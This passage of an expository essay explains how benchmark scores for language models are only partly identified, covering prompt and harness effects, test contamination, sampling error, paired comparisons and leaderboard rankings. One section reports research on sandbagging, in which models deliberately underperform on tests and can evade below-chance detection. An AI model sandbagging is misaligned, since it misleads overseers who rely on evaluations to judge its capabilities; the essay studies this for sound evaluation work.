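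Disagreements could still depend on a single odd rule, so Qin and Tong tested this on six benchmarks. For each question with conflicting answers, they removed one rule at a time, and the conflict remained in 71 of 76 cases. This is only partly reassuring, because they chose the rules themselves and, for the randomly drawn benchmarks, could see the results while choosing.

For future audits, they recommend fixing the list before seeing any results and recording a reason for including or excluding each rule. This makes it harder to tailor the width, though it cannot guarantee that the list is complete. The same objection applies to a single score, which rests on a list of one specification, and readers usually cannot see which others were considered.

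### Averaging over prompts

Another objection is that prompts can be treated as a population, like voters in a poll, so the average accuracy over them can be reported as a single number instead of a range. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for estimating accuracy across many prompts. It tests a model on a small share of prompt and question combinations, then uses a statistical model to predict the rest. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, it accurately estimated the spread of scores over 100 prompt templates with about as many model queries as testing two templates in full.

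The evaluator can then report whichever figure suits the purpose. Polo and colleagues suggest the median for typical performance, the 5th percentile for users with no skill at writing prompts and the 95th for experts. Once the evaluator fixes the templates and their weights, each of these figures is point-identified, and only sampling error remains.

This objection is right when the prompts come from a real population whose make-up the evaluator knows. A company with a record of its customers' prompts can sample from them and report the average. If the make-up is unknown, the average is known only to within a range. Suppose a model scores 90% on short prompts and 70% on long ones. Its average is 80% if customers use both equally often, but could be anywhere from 70% to 90% if nobody knows how often they use each. Templates written by a language model, like those of Hua and colleagues, are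 not a sample of what customers type.

A single well-chosen prompt also cannot represent the whole population of prompts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that the best template for one model was also the best for another on only about 30% of datasets.

Harnesses are harder to average over, because evaluators usually test so few. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, treated the harnesses on 22 agent benchmarks as samples from a population and estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and harness, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for the models themselves. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking would be:

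reliability = M / (M + H/n)

Here M is the variance between models in average performance, H is the variance due to some models suiting some harnesses better than others, and n is the number of harnesses. If H equals M, two harnesses give a reliability of at most 0.67, however many tasks the evaluator adds. On the benchmarks studied, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. The average over harnesses is in principle a single number, but two or three harnesses are too few to estimate it well. It is also the wrong number for a customer who will use one particular harness, or for a researcher who wants to know the most a model can do.

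Averaging makes least sense for scoring rules. On RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 leads Gemma-4 by 72.6% to 66.2% when the two methods are weighted equally, but Gemma would lead if the probability method had 60% of the weight. No population of users determines the right weights, so the evaluator should choose the method that fits the intended use or report both scores.

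## Scores that do not measure the quantity of interest

A score can be exact and still leave a range of possible values for the quantity a reader cares about, when the test measured something else. SWE-bench Verified counts a coding task as solved when the model's code passes the tests, but a software team may want to know how often a project's maintainers would accept the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and would have merged only about half of those that passed the tests. This figure adjusts for the maintainers' strictness, since they also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that the projects had merged.

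No one could have inferred this from the test score alone. If a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers reject everything that fails, they might accept its code on anywhere from 0 to 60% of tasks. The assumption about failures looks roughly right, because maintainers accepted a failing change on only one of the 27 issues where they checked. METR does not conclude that models cannot write acceptable code. The agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had one attempt and no feedback, and better prompting might have closed much of the gap.

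### When evidence settles a decision

Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, give a general test for this problem. The test groups together all candidates with the same evidence. The evidence settles a decision only if, within each group, the right decision is the same for every candidate. For example, two chatbots might have identical results on a medical exam, but one of them leaks patient data. A hospital that will only deploy a chatbot that keeps data private can't decide from the exam results, because the feasible set for the decision contains both "deploy" and "do not deploy".

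Any rule that uses only the evidence gives the same decision for two candidates with the same evidence, so it is wrong for at least one of them if they need different decisions. If each group of candidates with the same evidence has a single right decision, a list of those decisions is a rule that works. Further calculation on the same evidence therefore cannot help. For example, an average or a confidence interval computed from the exam results would be the same for both chatbots.

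Mansouri and Arai simulated candidates for which a benchmark captured only part of the quantity that mattered in deployment. Intervals designed for 95% coverage contained the true benchmark quantity 94.98% of the time, but the deployment quantity only 10.07% of the time. Coverage rose to 94.91% when the intervals also allowed for the part that the benchmark missed:

|deployment quantity − prediction| ≤ d + R × g

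Here d is the largest possible error on the benchmark quantity, g is the size of the part of the deployment quantity that the benchmark misses, and R is how far candidates with identical benchmark results can differ in that part. Even an error-free benchmark result (d = 0) leaves the deployment quantity uncertain by R × g in either direction. At the largest g in the simulation, error-free results settled the decision for only 45.4% of candidates. The simulation's designers knew g and could set R. A real evaluator has to get R from other data or assume it, and cannot use the benchmark to check that assumption.

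They also tried the approach on JARVIS, a public collection of calculated properties of materials. The task was to decide whether a material's band gap exceeded one electronvolt, using a model's prediction of a different property, its formation energy. Following the majority among materials with similar predictions gave the wrong decision for 20.3% of materials. Deciding only when all the similar materials agreed, and otherwise measuring the band gap, reduced wrong decisions to 0.128%. However, this settled only 2.46% of cases without measurement, so nearly all of the improvement came from measuring the band gap. The extra measurements are worthwhile if each costs less than about a fifth as much as a wrong decision.

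Mansouri and Arai report that 97.9% of the groups in Tox21, a set of toxicity tests on chemical compounds, were mixed. The majority rule was still wrong only 1.19% of the time. A single exception among hundreds of compounds makes a group mixed, so evidence can fail this test and still support good decisions. Measuring the unsettled compounds would be worthwhile only if a wrong decision cost at least about 85 times as much as a measurement.

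Most of these data come from toxicology and materials science, some come from a small test on handwritten digits, and none come from language models. The logical test applies to any benchmark, but the percentages do not show how often language-model benchmarks leave a decision open.

### Why more questions of the same kind do not help

*Beyond Local Accuracy* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. The models read a few facts and rules and judged whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The researchers wanted to know whether a model follows the logic. If it does, its answer should change when an edit changes the right answer and stay the same when an edit is irrelevant.

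They defined seven possible behaviours, one ideal and six flawed. One flawed model always keeps its original answer, for example, and another changes its answer after any edit. The rest depend on which of the labels A, B and C stands for "true", or on whether the evaluator reads the model's written answer or the probabilities it assigns to the options. On the original questions, all seven give the same answers. The table shows how many behaviours an evaluator can tell apart as the test grows:

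| What the evaluator observes | Distinguishable groups | Flawed behaviours that still look ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 1 | 6 |
| Also an edit that changes the right answer | 2 | 3 |
| Also an irrelevant edit | 3 | 2 |
| Also both ways of reading the answer | 5 | 1 |
| Also all six assignments of labels | 7 | 0 |

Luo and colleagues prove that a test identifies a property only if any two behaviours that differ in the property also differ in at least one observation. This is Mansouri and Arai's condition, with behaviours in place of candidates, and it does not depend on the number of questions. The model that never updates its answer matches the ideal one on the original questions, whether there are a hundred or a million. Adding more original questions makes the estimate of accuracy on them more precise but provides no information about accuracy on edited ones.

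The full test has 36 combinations of question version, label assignment and way of reading the answer, but two of them are enough to separate the ideal behaviour from the six flawed ones. One uses an edit that changes the right answer, and the other uses an irrelevant edit. This holds only for the seven listed behaviours, and an eighth might require more combinations.

Mansouri and Arai found a similar pattern when they added one measurement to the JARVIS evidence. A measurement resembling formation energy settled 15.1% of cases, while a second calculation of the band gap settled 72.0% and led to fewer errors. Most evaluators could not expect so large a contrast, because the second calculation was almost a copy of the target (correlation 0.98).

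Luo and colleagues then tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models answered 62.0% of the original questions correctly. They answered both the original and the changed version correctly, and kept their answer after the irrelevant edit, in only 32.4% of cases. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, since the second figure requires three successes and the first requires one. A reader given only the first figure could conclude only that the second was between 0 and 62.0%.

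In an earlier round, most failures came from the changed questions. When the models had answered the original question correctly, they kept their answer after 91.8% of irrelevant edits but answered only 16.8% of the changed versions correctly. The two kinds of edit also differed in length and wording, which may explain some of the difference. The puzzles were artificial, so the study does not show how often larger models fail this way on ordinary tasks.

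### Certifying a whole family of tasks

Claims such as "this model can add" cover far more tasks than anyone can test. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML 2026) examines when a finite test can support such claims. The answer depends on whether the claim concerns average performance or every task.

NIST's generalized accuracy is an average over one population of questions. Wu and colleagues consider several populations at once, such as the questions that different groups of customers ask. If the groups have no questions in common, the evaluator has to test each one separately, and the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of groups. If the questions overlap, one shared sample can serve all the groups. The evaluator draws questions from a common pool and reweights the results, so that a question twice as common among nurses as in the pool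 counts double in the nurses' average. To estimate every group's average to within ε, with a probability of at most δ that any estimate misses, the number of tests grows in proportion to:

(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

Here m is the number of groups, and V measures how far the groups' questions depart from the common pool. If each group draws evenly from half of the pool, V is at most 1. In that case, with δ at 5%, raising the number of groups from 10 to 1,000 less than doubles the number of tests the formula gives, while separate testing would need 100 times as many as before. The result requires no assumptions about the model, but the evaluator must know how often each group asks each kind of question.

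Claims that a model succeeds on every task are much harder to support with tests. There are about 1.1 trillion pairs of numbers below 2²⁰ (roughly a million). Suppose a model adds all of these pairs correctly except for one block of 1,000 in an unknown location. A million tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting the block, so the evaluator would almost certainly see the same perfect record as for a model that never fails. Wu and colleagues prove that choosing later tests based on earlier results does not solve the problem. Assuming that the model is simple does not solve it either, because even a very small program can fail on such a block.

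The average is still easy to estimate. If a model makes no errors on a million random tests, its error rate is below about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. But at that rate, it could still get about 3.3 million of the 1.1 trillion sums wrong. This uncertainty is strictly sampling error, since testing every pair would remove it, but running enough tests to do so is impractical.

Knowing more about how the model works can make certification possible. Suppose an evaluator knows that a program checks whether the number of ones among certain digits of a binary input is odd or even, but doesn't know whether it uses the right digits. A program that uses the wrong digits gives the wrong answer on exactly half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would miss the fault about one time in a million. Wu and colleagues expect neural networks to be more like the addition example, although their proof covers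 only logic circuits.

### Scores that set a lower limit on capability

Researchers and safety teams often want to know the most a model can do. If a model solves 60% of tasks it has not seen before, and the grading is right, it can solve at least 60%. It might have solved more with a better prompt, harness or budget, in which case the evaluation under-elicited its capability. The feasible set for its capability therefore runs from 60% to 100%.

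Recent measurements suggest that the shortfall can be large. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three harnesses on tasks that require web browsing and file reading. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points depending on the harness. That figure excludes runs affected by a software defect, and counting them as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. The simplest harness also had different tools from the other two, which may account for some of the effect. Among Anthropic's models, the strongest gained the most from the more structured harnesses on the harder tasks, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness.

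A model's score with each harness is a lower bound on its capability, so the highest score is the most informative. That score needs an allowance for sampling error, because chance tends to inflate the highest of several noisy scores.

Token budgets matter for the same reason. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on each task, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that a cap cuts off the longest tasks first. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model it tested could complete one simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The news site The Decoder reports a study of offensive cyber tasks in which raising the budget from two to ten million tokens increased the length of task that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of human work. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate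 what AI agents can actually do* describes an AISI study of seven benchmarks in which larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25 percent and newer models benefited most.

Lower limits on two models' capabilities do not show which model is more capable. A model that scores 50% might overtake one that scores 60% if both had better harnesses or larger budgets. *Mind the Cap* (2026) compares models that reason in the original language on multilingual tasks with the same models translating first. Under a tight limit on output length, the worse method can even score higher.

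A model may also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment that gave models a target accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU and compared the results with their normal scores. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were also better at underperforming. The experiment shows that models can sandbag when told to, but it does not show how often they do so in ordinary tests. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that sandbagging is hard to detect because it means performing below a capability that the evaluator may not know. It therefore counts an answer as sandbagged only if the answer is wrong and a language model that has read the full record, including the reasoning, judges the error to be deliberate.

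A score below chance may indicate that a model is giving wrong answers to questions it can answer correctly. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) takes this idea from psychology, where clinicians use it to detect patients who exaggerate memory problems. On questions with four options, random guessing scores about 25%. Suppose a model scores 10% on a large test. If it guesses at random on every question it can't answer, those questions make up at most 40% of the test, because guessing on 40% would already produce a score of 10%. The model can therefore answer at least 60% of the questions, far more than its score suggests.

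A model can underperform deliberately without scoring below chance. The small models in *Below-Chance Blindness* that were told to underperform tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. If the right answers are spread evenly across four positions, a model that always picks the second option scores 25%, the same as random guessing. A model that can score 90% but aims for 60% stays well above chance.

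### Scores that exposure to the test has raised

When a model has seen test questions or answers during training, its score may overstate how well it can do on new ones. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured this effect with new database and programming tasks. Each task had four possible answers, and the right one depended on a private fact that nobody could infer from the task. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared them on the same tasks. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from about 25%, the level of guessing.

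Other experiments have found large gains. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model trained on six benchmarks scored an average of 10.8 points higher on them than a model trained on similar but clean data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) added up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test to the training data of very small models. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, and the larger of these models gained more.

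These experiments show what deliberate exposure can do, but most evaluators can't inspect the training data of the models they judge. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared accuracy on original and paraphrased questions, because a model that had memorised a question should do better on the original wording. They first checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, and found an average gain of 18.7 points. Among 47 older public models, the differences in contamination were mostly close to zero, though one model reached 16.4 points on a mathematics benchmark. The ranking barely changed when they used the paraphrased questions. If all models have had similar exposure, their scores rise together, so a ranking can be right even when every score is too high.

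But paraphrasing cannot rule out contamination. Xiao and Cheng's method missed models trained on the paraphrased questions, and they caught those models only by using newly written questions. In Singh's results, rewording the tasks changed the gain from exposure by at most 0.35 points, so comparing original and reworded tasks would have missed nearly all of that gain. A small difference between scores on the two versions is therefore weak evidence that a score is free of contamination.

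### When both effects may be present

If a model may have seen the test and may also have performed below its ability, its capability could be lower or higher than its score. Let s be the score, c the most that exposure could have added, and u the most that weak elicitation or sandbagging could have taken away. Capability then lies between s − c and s + u, cut off at 0 and 100%. For a score of 70%, using Singh's largest effect of about 11 points for c and Starace's largest of 28 for u would give a range of 59% to 98%. These values come from other models and tasks, so they may be wrong for a new evaluation. If c and u are unknown, the range is 0 to 100%.

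Overly strict tests can make SWE-bench Verified scores too low, but prior exposure to the benchmark's tasks or solutions can make them too high. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about the benchmark, and all three recalled details of its tasks or solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the original fix for a task, including the line numbers, when given only the task's ID. A model's score is therefore not a safe lower limit on how many similar, unseen tasks it could solve.

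New, unpublished questions can largely remove the effect of exposure, and a score on them is again a lower limit on what the model can do. Better harnesses and larger budgets can raise that limit, but they can't set an upper limit, because a better method might exist. An evaluator who had stopped at 20 million tokens on AISI's simulated attack would have seen only failures and no sign that a larger budget would lead to success.

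## Sampling error and comparisons between models

The ends of a feasible set are estimates, because a different sample of items would change them. In the 1,000-item example with 60 missing results, the bounds of 85% and 91% are both ordinary proportions, with standard errors of 1.13 and 0.90 percentage points respectively.

### Widening the set

The simplest way to allow for sampling error is to extend the estimated feasible set by 1.96 standard errors at each end, as in a usual 95% confidence interval. This gives a range of 82.8% to 92.8%. Such a range contains the whole true feasible set in about 95% of samples.

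Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, showed that a range built to contain the whole feasible set is wider than necessary for a reader who only wants to know the true accuracy. The true accuracy is a single value in that set, so a range can contain it while missing part of the set.

The saving comes from the fact that the true accuracy can be close to only one end of a wide set. Suppose the model would have failed all 60 missing items, so that its true accuracy equals the lower bound. The range will then miss the truth only if its lower end lands too high. Its upper end is no danger, because the upper bound is six points away, or more than five standard errors. The whole 5% risk of error can go on one side, which reduces the multiplier from 1.96 to 1.645. Nobody knows which end the truth is near, so the evaluator uses the smaller multiplier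 at both:

lower end = 85% − 1.645 × 1.13 points = 83.1%

upper end = 91% + 1.645 × 0.90 points = 92.5%

| Items | Feasible set | 95% confidence set for the true accuracy | 95% confidence set for the whole feasible set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 85% to 91% | 83.1% to 92.5% | 82.8% to 92.8% |
| 10,000 | 85% to 91% | 84.4% to 91.5% | 84.3% to 91.6% |
| 100,000 | 85% to 91% | 84.8% to 91.1% | 84.8% to 91.2% |

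The confidence set for the true accuracy is 9.3 points wide with 1,000 items, 7.1 with 10,000 and 6.3 with 100,000. Adding items narrows the set toward the six points caused by the missing results, but never below six. These figures treat the items as a random draw from a larger pool, so they apply to generalized accuracy.

The wider confidence set, which covers the whole feasible set, is sometimes the better choice. Molinari cites Henry and Onatski's argument that policymakers may prefer it when they want a decision to hold up under every possible value. It also makes sense when no single true value exists. In some surveys, for example, people give the chance of a future event as an interval because their belief is imprecise. Similarly, when several equally acceptable scoring rules produce a range of scores, none of those scores is the true one.

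### When few results are missing

The multiplier of 1.645 is too small when the feasible set is very narrow. Suppose the model got 850 items right and 149 wrong, and one result is missing. The set runs from 85.0% to 85.1%, so the true accuracy is close to both ends, and the range can miss it on either side. The range would then contain the true accuracy in only about 91% of samples. It would also be 3.8 points wide, narrower than the usual 4.4-point interval for complete data, even though a result is missing.

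Imbens and Manski avoid this by letting the multiplier C depend on the width of the set:

Φ(C + width/SE) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and SE is the larger of the two standard errors. If the model got 850 of the 1,000 items right, C is 1.96 with no missing results, 1.92 with one, 1.69 with ten and 1.645 with 60.

Stoye (2009), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found a hidden assumption in their most general result. The proof works only if the estimated width is unusually accurate when the true width is close to zero. Missing results meet this condition because, if items never go missing, every sample has complete results and the estimated width is exactly zero. The correction therefore doesn't change the range of 83.1% to 92.5%.

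The condition can fail when the two bounds come from separate measurements, such as a lower bound on accuracy from one grader and an upper bound from another. Even if the true bounds were equal, their estimates would differ by chance, and the estimated upper bound could fall below the lower one. In such cases, Stoye's 2007 draft of the paper treats the width as zero whenever the estimated width is below a small cut-off, and calculates a separate multiplier for each end. The resulting range is empty if the estimated upper bound is far enough below the lower one. An empty range is a warning that an assumption is wrong, as when two graders' ranges do not overlap.

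### Sampling error in practice

All these calculations need a correct standard error, and the usual formula is often too optimistic. It assumes that the items are independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage or translate one problem into several languages. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of its questions wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared the usual standard errors of Anthropic models' scores with clustered ones, which allow for related questions:

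| Benchmark | Related questions | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Same passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | Same mathematics problem in different languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Same passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

MGSM has 2,500 questions but only 250 distinct problems. Its ratio of 1.88 means its score is about as precise as one from 700 independent questions. If the items in the 1,000-item example were related to the same degree, the confidence set for the true accuracy would widen from 83.1%–92.5% to 81.5%–93.8%.

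Evaluators also overlook sources of error other than clustering. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Correcting a standard error that is 50% too small means doubling it.

Some evaluators run a benchmark several times and report how much the score varies. This measures only the inconsistency of the model's answers, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls prediction noise. It leaves out data noise, the uncertainty about generalized accuracy that comes from the selection of questions. Wang criticises the confidence intervals published with Terminal-Bench for this omission.

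Repeated runs are still useful, because averaging them reduces prediction noise. Miller considers a case where the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Compared with one answer per question, averaging K answers multiplies the variance of the score by (1 + 2/K)/3. Two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more answers can never remove the final third, which is data noise and shrinks only with more questions.

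Lowering the model's temperature does not have the same effect as averaging over repeated runs. In a similar example with true-or-false questions, a temperature of zero removes the prediction noise but triples the data noise, because the model then gets each question either always right or always wrong. The total variance for a single run stays the same, and the evaluator can no longer reduce it by averaging.

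### Comparing two models on the same questions

Comparisons between models can be much more precise than the models' individual scores. If two models answer the same questions, a hard set lowers both scores, so much of the data noise cancels out of the difference. A paired comparison uses this by calculating the difference on each question and then averaging.

Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, for models that solve about half of them:

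| Method of comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons, so averaging helped a great deal. In one test of two training methods on SWE-bench Verified, a paired comparison put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging over five successive versions of each model raised that figure to 3.5. Wang's rule of thumb for a single run is that the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score.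 The data all come from tests whose answers are marked right or wrong, and the analysis does not adjust for related questions.

Pairing can reveal a difference that separate confidence intervals hide. Suppose model A scores 90% on 1,000 items and model B scores 87%. Their 95% intervals are 88.1% to 91.9% and 84.9% to 89.1%, which overlap. But suppose that A alone matched the key on 3.5% of items and B alone on 0.5%, while on all the others they were both marked right or both marked wrong. The paired standard error is then:

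√((0.035 + 0.005 − 0.03²)/1,000) = 0.63 points

The 95% interval for A's lead is 1.8 to 4.2 points, well above zero.

### Wrong keys that affect both models

The answer key may also be wrong, and here too the models share the problem. As before, suppose that each item has exactly one right answer. The effect of a wrong key on A's lead then depends on how the two models answered:

| Models' answers | Share of items | Effect of a wrong key on A's lead |
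|---|---|---|
| Both match the key | 86.5% | None, because both are wrong |
| Only A matches the key | 3.5% | Falls by one item, or by two if B is right |
| Only B matches the key | 0.5% | Rises by one item, or by two if A is right |
| Neither matches, and their answers differ | 1.0% | Rises by one if A is right, falls by one if B is right |
| Neither matches, and their answers are the same | 8.5% | None, because both are right or both are wrong |

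Let a be the share of items on which only A matches the key, b the share on which only B does, and d the share on which neither does and their answers differ. If at most a share e of the keys is wrong, the sharp bounds are:

smallest lead = a − b − 2 × min(e, a) − min(d, max(e − a, 0))

largest lead = a − b + 2 × min(e, b) + min(d, max(e − b, 0))

If at most 1% of the keys are wrong, A's lead is smallest when all the wrong keys are on items where only A matched the key and B's answer was correct. Correcting each of these keys reduces A's lead by two items, so the lead falls from 3 points to 1. The lead is largest when half of the wrong keys are on the items that only B matched, which adds 1 point, and the other half are on items that neither matched, which adds 0.5. A's true lead is therefore between 1 and 4.5 points.

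If as many as 6.5% of the keys could be wrong, roughly the estimated share of faulty questions in MMLU, A's lead over B is between −5 and +5 points. It cannot fall outside that range because the models gave different answers on only 5% of the items. Bounding each model's score separately puts A between 83.5% and 96.5% and B between 80.5% and 93.5%. Subtracting those ranges gives a lead of −10 to +16 points, which is far too wide, for the same reason as in the bail and voting examples.

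When the evaluator knows only a maximum share of wrong keys, the models' separate ranges correctly show whether their order is settled. The ranges begin to overlap when that maximum reaches 1.5%, which is also the point at which A's lead could disappear. When the evaluator knows more about the keys, overlap can be misleading. For example, if an auditor checks the 50 items on which the models' answers differ and finds every key correct, A's lead on the benchmark is exactly 3 points, because any remaining wrong key affects both models equally. Yet 65 of the other 950 keys could still be wrong, so the separate ranges are as wide as before and overlap by ten points.

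An evaluator who only wants to compare two models can therefore check 50 keys instead of 1,000, but that audit would not be enough to estimate either model's accuracy.

Missing results do not cancel in this way. If both models lack results on the same 60 items, A might have solved all of them and B none, or the reverse. The difference in accuracy is then uncertain by 12 points, twice the uncertainty in each model's accuracy. Subtracting the separate ranges gives the correct range for the difference.

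The range for A's lead must also allow for sampling error. If at most 1% of the answer keys are wrong, the 95% confidence set for the lead runs from just below zero to about 5.5 points on 1,000 items, and from 0.7 to 4.8 points on 10,000. Only the larger benchmark shows that A is better, and neither shows exactly by how much.

### Finding the best of many models

Leaderboards compare dozens of models at once, which makes it more likely that one will appear better than another by chance. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the usual 5% level. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations. Mandujano Reyes then compared six small models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly when tested one at a time,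 but only three did after a correction for the number of tests. One of those three narrowly missed significance under another defensible method.

*The Leaderboard Lottery* (ICML 2026) found that the model at the top of a leaderboard was truly the best only 0 to 58% of the time. It used data calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, and repeatedly redrew the test prompts. Confidence intervals for individual models do not show how often the top model is truly the best, because each interval describes one model's accuracy and not whether that model beats all the others.

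The paper proposes reporting a set of plausible winners instead. Its method, multiple comparisons with the best, compares the models on the same prompts and keeps every model whose shortfall from the leader could be due to chance. It allows a large enough margin for chance that the set includes the true best model at least 95% of the time. On the leaderboard tasks, these sets contained 8 to 35 models. A buyer who chooses the wrong model from the set might lose little, since models that are hard to separate are often almost equally good. But on a small benchmark, a plausible winner could be considerably worse than the leader.

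Chance also tends to inflate the winner's score, as it does the best of several harness scores. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate this effect by repeatedly ranking the models on random samples of a benchmark's tasks. They measure how much better each sample's winner does on that sample than on the full benchmark, then scale the result to the full benchmark's size.

Their SWE-bench Verified data, from February 2026, include 173 combinations of model and harness. Two were tied for first place at 79.2%, and the correction lowers both to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest was for a LiveBench test with only 50 tasks. Halving the overstatement in a top score takes about four times as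 many tasks.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top model's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The method can overcorrect when the real differences between models are about as large as the sampling error, and it does not account for wrong answer keys, grader errors or models' prior exposure to the test.

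Leaderboards based on votes can be sensitive to bad data even when they have very little sampling error. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* reports that removing 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena can change which model ranks first. The method searches for the most influential votes, so removing the same number at random would rarely have this effect. But if an evaluator cannot rule out that 3 in 100,000 votes are spurious, the feasible set includes more than one possible winner.

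### Rank sets

A rank set lists all the positions that a model could hold. Chatzi and colleagues define it by counting the models that are certainly better or certainly worse. With k models in total:

best possible rank = 1 + number of models that are certainly better

worst possible rank = k − number of models that are certainly worse

On AgentDojo, only the order of Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini depends on the scoring rule, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rank set is 1 and the other two models' rank sets are both 2 to 3.

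When sampling error is the source of the uncertainty, Chatzi and colleagues construct a joint confidence region for all the models' win rates. They count one model as certainly better than another only if it has the higher win rate everywhere in that region. With enough human comparisons, the probability that every rank set is correct is at least the chosen level, such as 95%. This is a stronger guarantee than 95% for each model separately, because separate guarantees could still leave several sets on a long leaderboard wrong.

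Xu and colleagues report a less demanding version, the range of ranks each model held in the middle 80% of their samples. Both leaders on SWE-bench Verified could rank anywhere from first to sixth. The paper also groups models whose ranges share at least one rank into tiers, and the top tier has 13 members. Raising the level from 80% to 95% expands it to 24, so a list of "top-tier" models means little without the level.

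A model's rank set also depends on what the evaluator resamples. Neuhof and Benjamini found in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* that models' ranks on MMLU vary substantially from one subject to another. A rank set can therefore be narrow for MMLU's mix of subjects but wide for a user who will ask about only one of them.

An evaluator can account for wrong answer keys in a rank set by counting A as certainly better than B only if the entire confidence set for A's lead is above zero. If A and B are the only models compared and at most 1% of keys are wrong, either model could rank first on 1,000 items, but on 10,000 items A ranks first and B second.

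## How to report a range, and how readers respond

An evaluator who has computed a feasible set must decide what to publish. The range computed without assumptions is the hardest to dispute but often too wide to support many conclusions, and some readers may reject any assumption that narrows it. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, restates the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which he introduced in 2003: the stronger the assumptions behind a conclusion, the less credible it is.

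In the example with 60 missing results, anyone who believes the model would have solved about 54 of the missing items must also believe it would have solved at least 30, but the reverse does not hold. The range of 88% to 91% is therefore at least as credible as the single score of 90.4%. The law does not rank two assumptions when neither implies the other, and it includes no method for judging credibility.

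Readers of a single score cannot see which assumption produced it. Two evaluators can publish 85.0% and 90.4% from the same records when they disagree only about the 60 missing items. Manski calls such contradictory claims "dueling certitudes". Both evaluators could accept the range of 85% to 91%, and this kind of agreement is one of his reasons for starting with weak assumptions.

Researchers sometimes avoid reporting a range by changing the question. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, criticises economists who estimate a policy's effect on a subgroup because they can do so exactly, even though the decision concerns everyone. Similarly, an evaluator can report exactly 90.4% accuracy on the 940 items with results, but accuracy on all 1,000 may differ. Evaluators can often narrow the range by rerunning the missing items.

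### Reasons for publishing one number

When Manski presented early work on bounds at a conference in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman objected: "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) examines the reasons people might have for this view.

Manski's evidence suggests that most readers of AI evaluations can tolerate a range, but not that they will interpret one correctly. He is answering the objection that readers cannot cope with uncertainty. In a story that economists tell, President Lyndon Johnson rejected a forecast with the words "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Manski replies that a clinical intolerance of uncertainty is rare. Surveys find that 3% to 7% of people ever have generalized anxiety disorder, the broader condition that includes it. He also points to the Bank of England, which publishes its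 growth forecasts as charts of possible outcomes.

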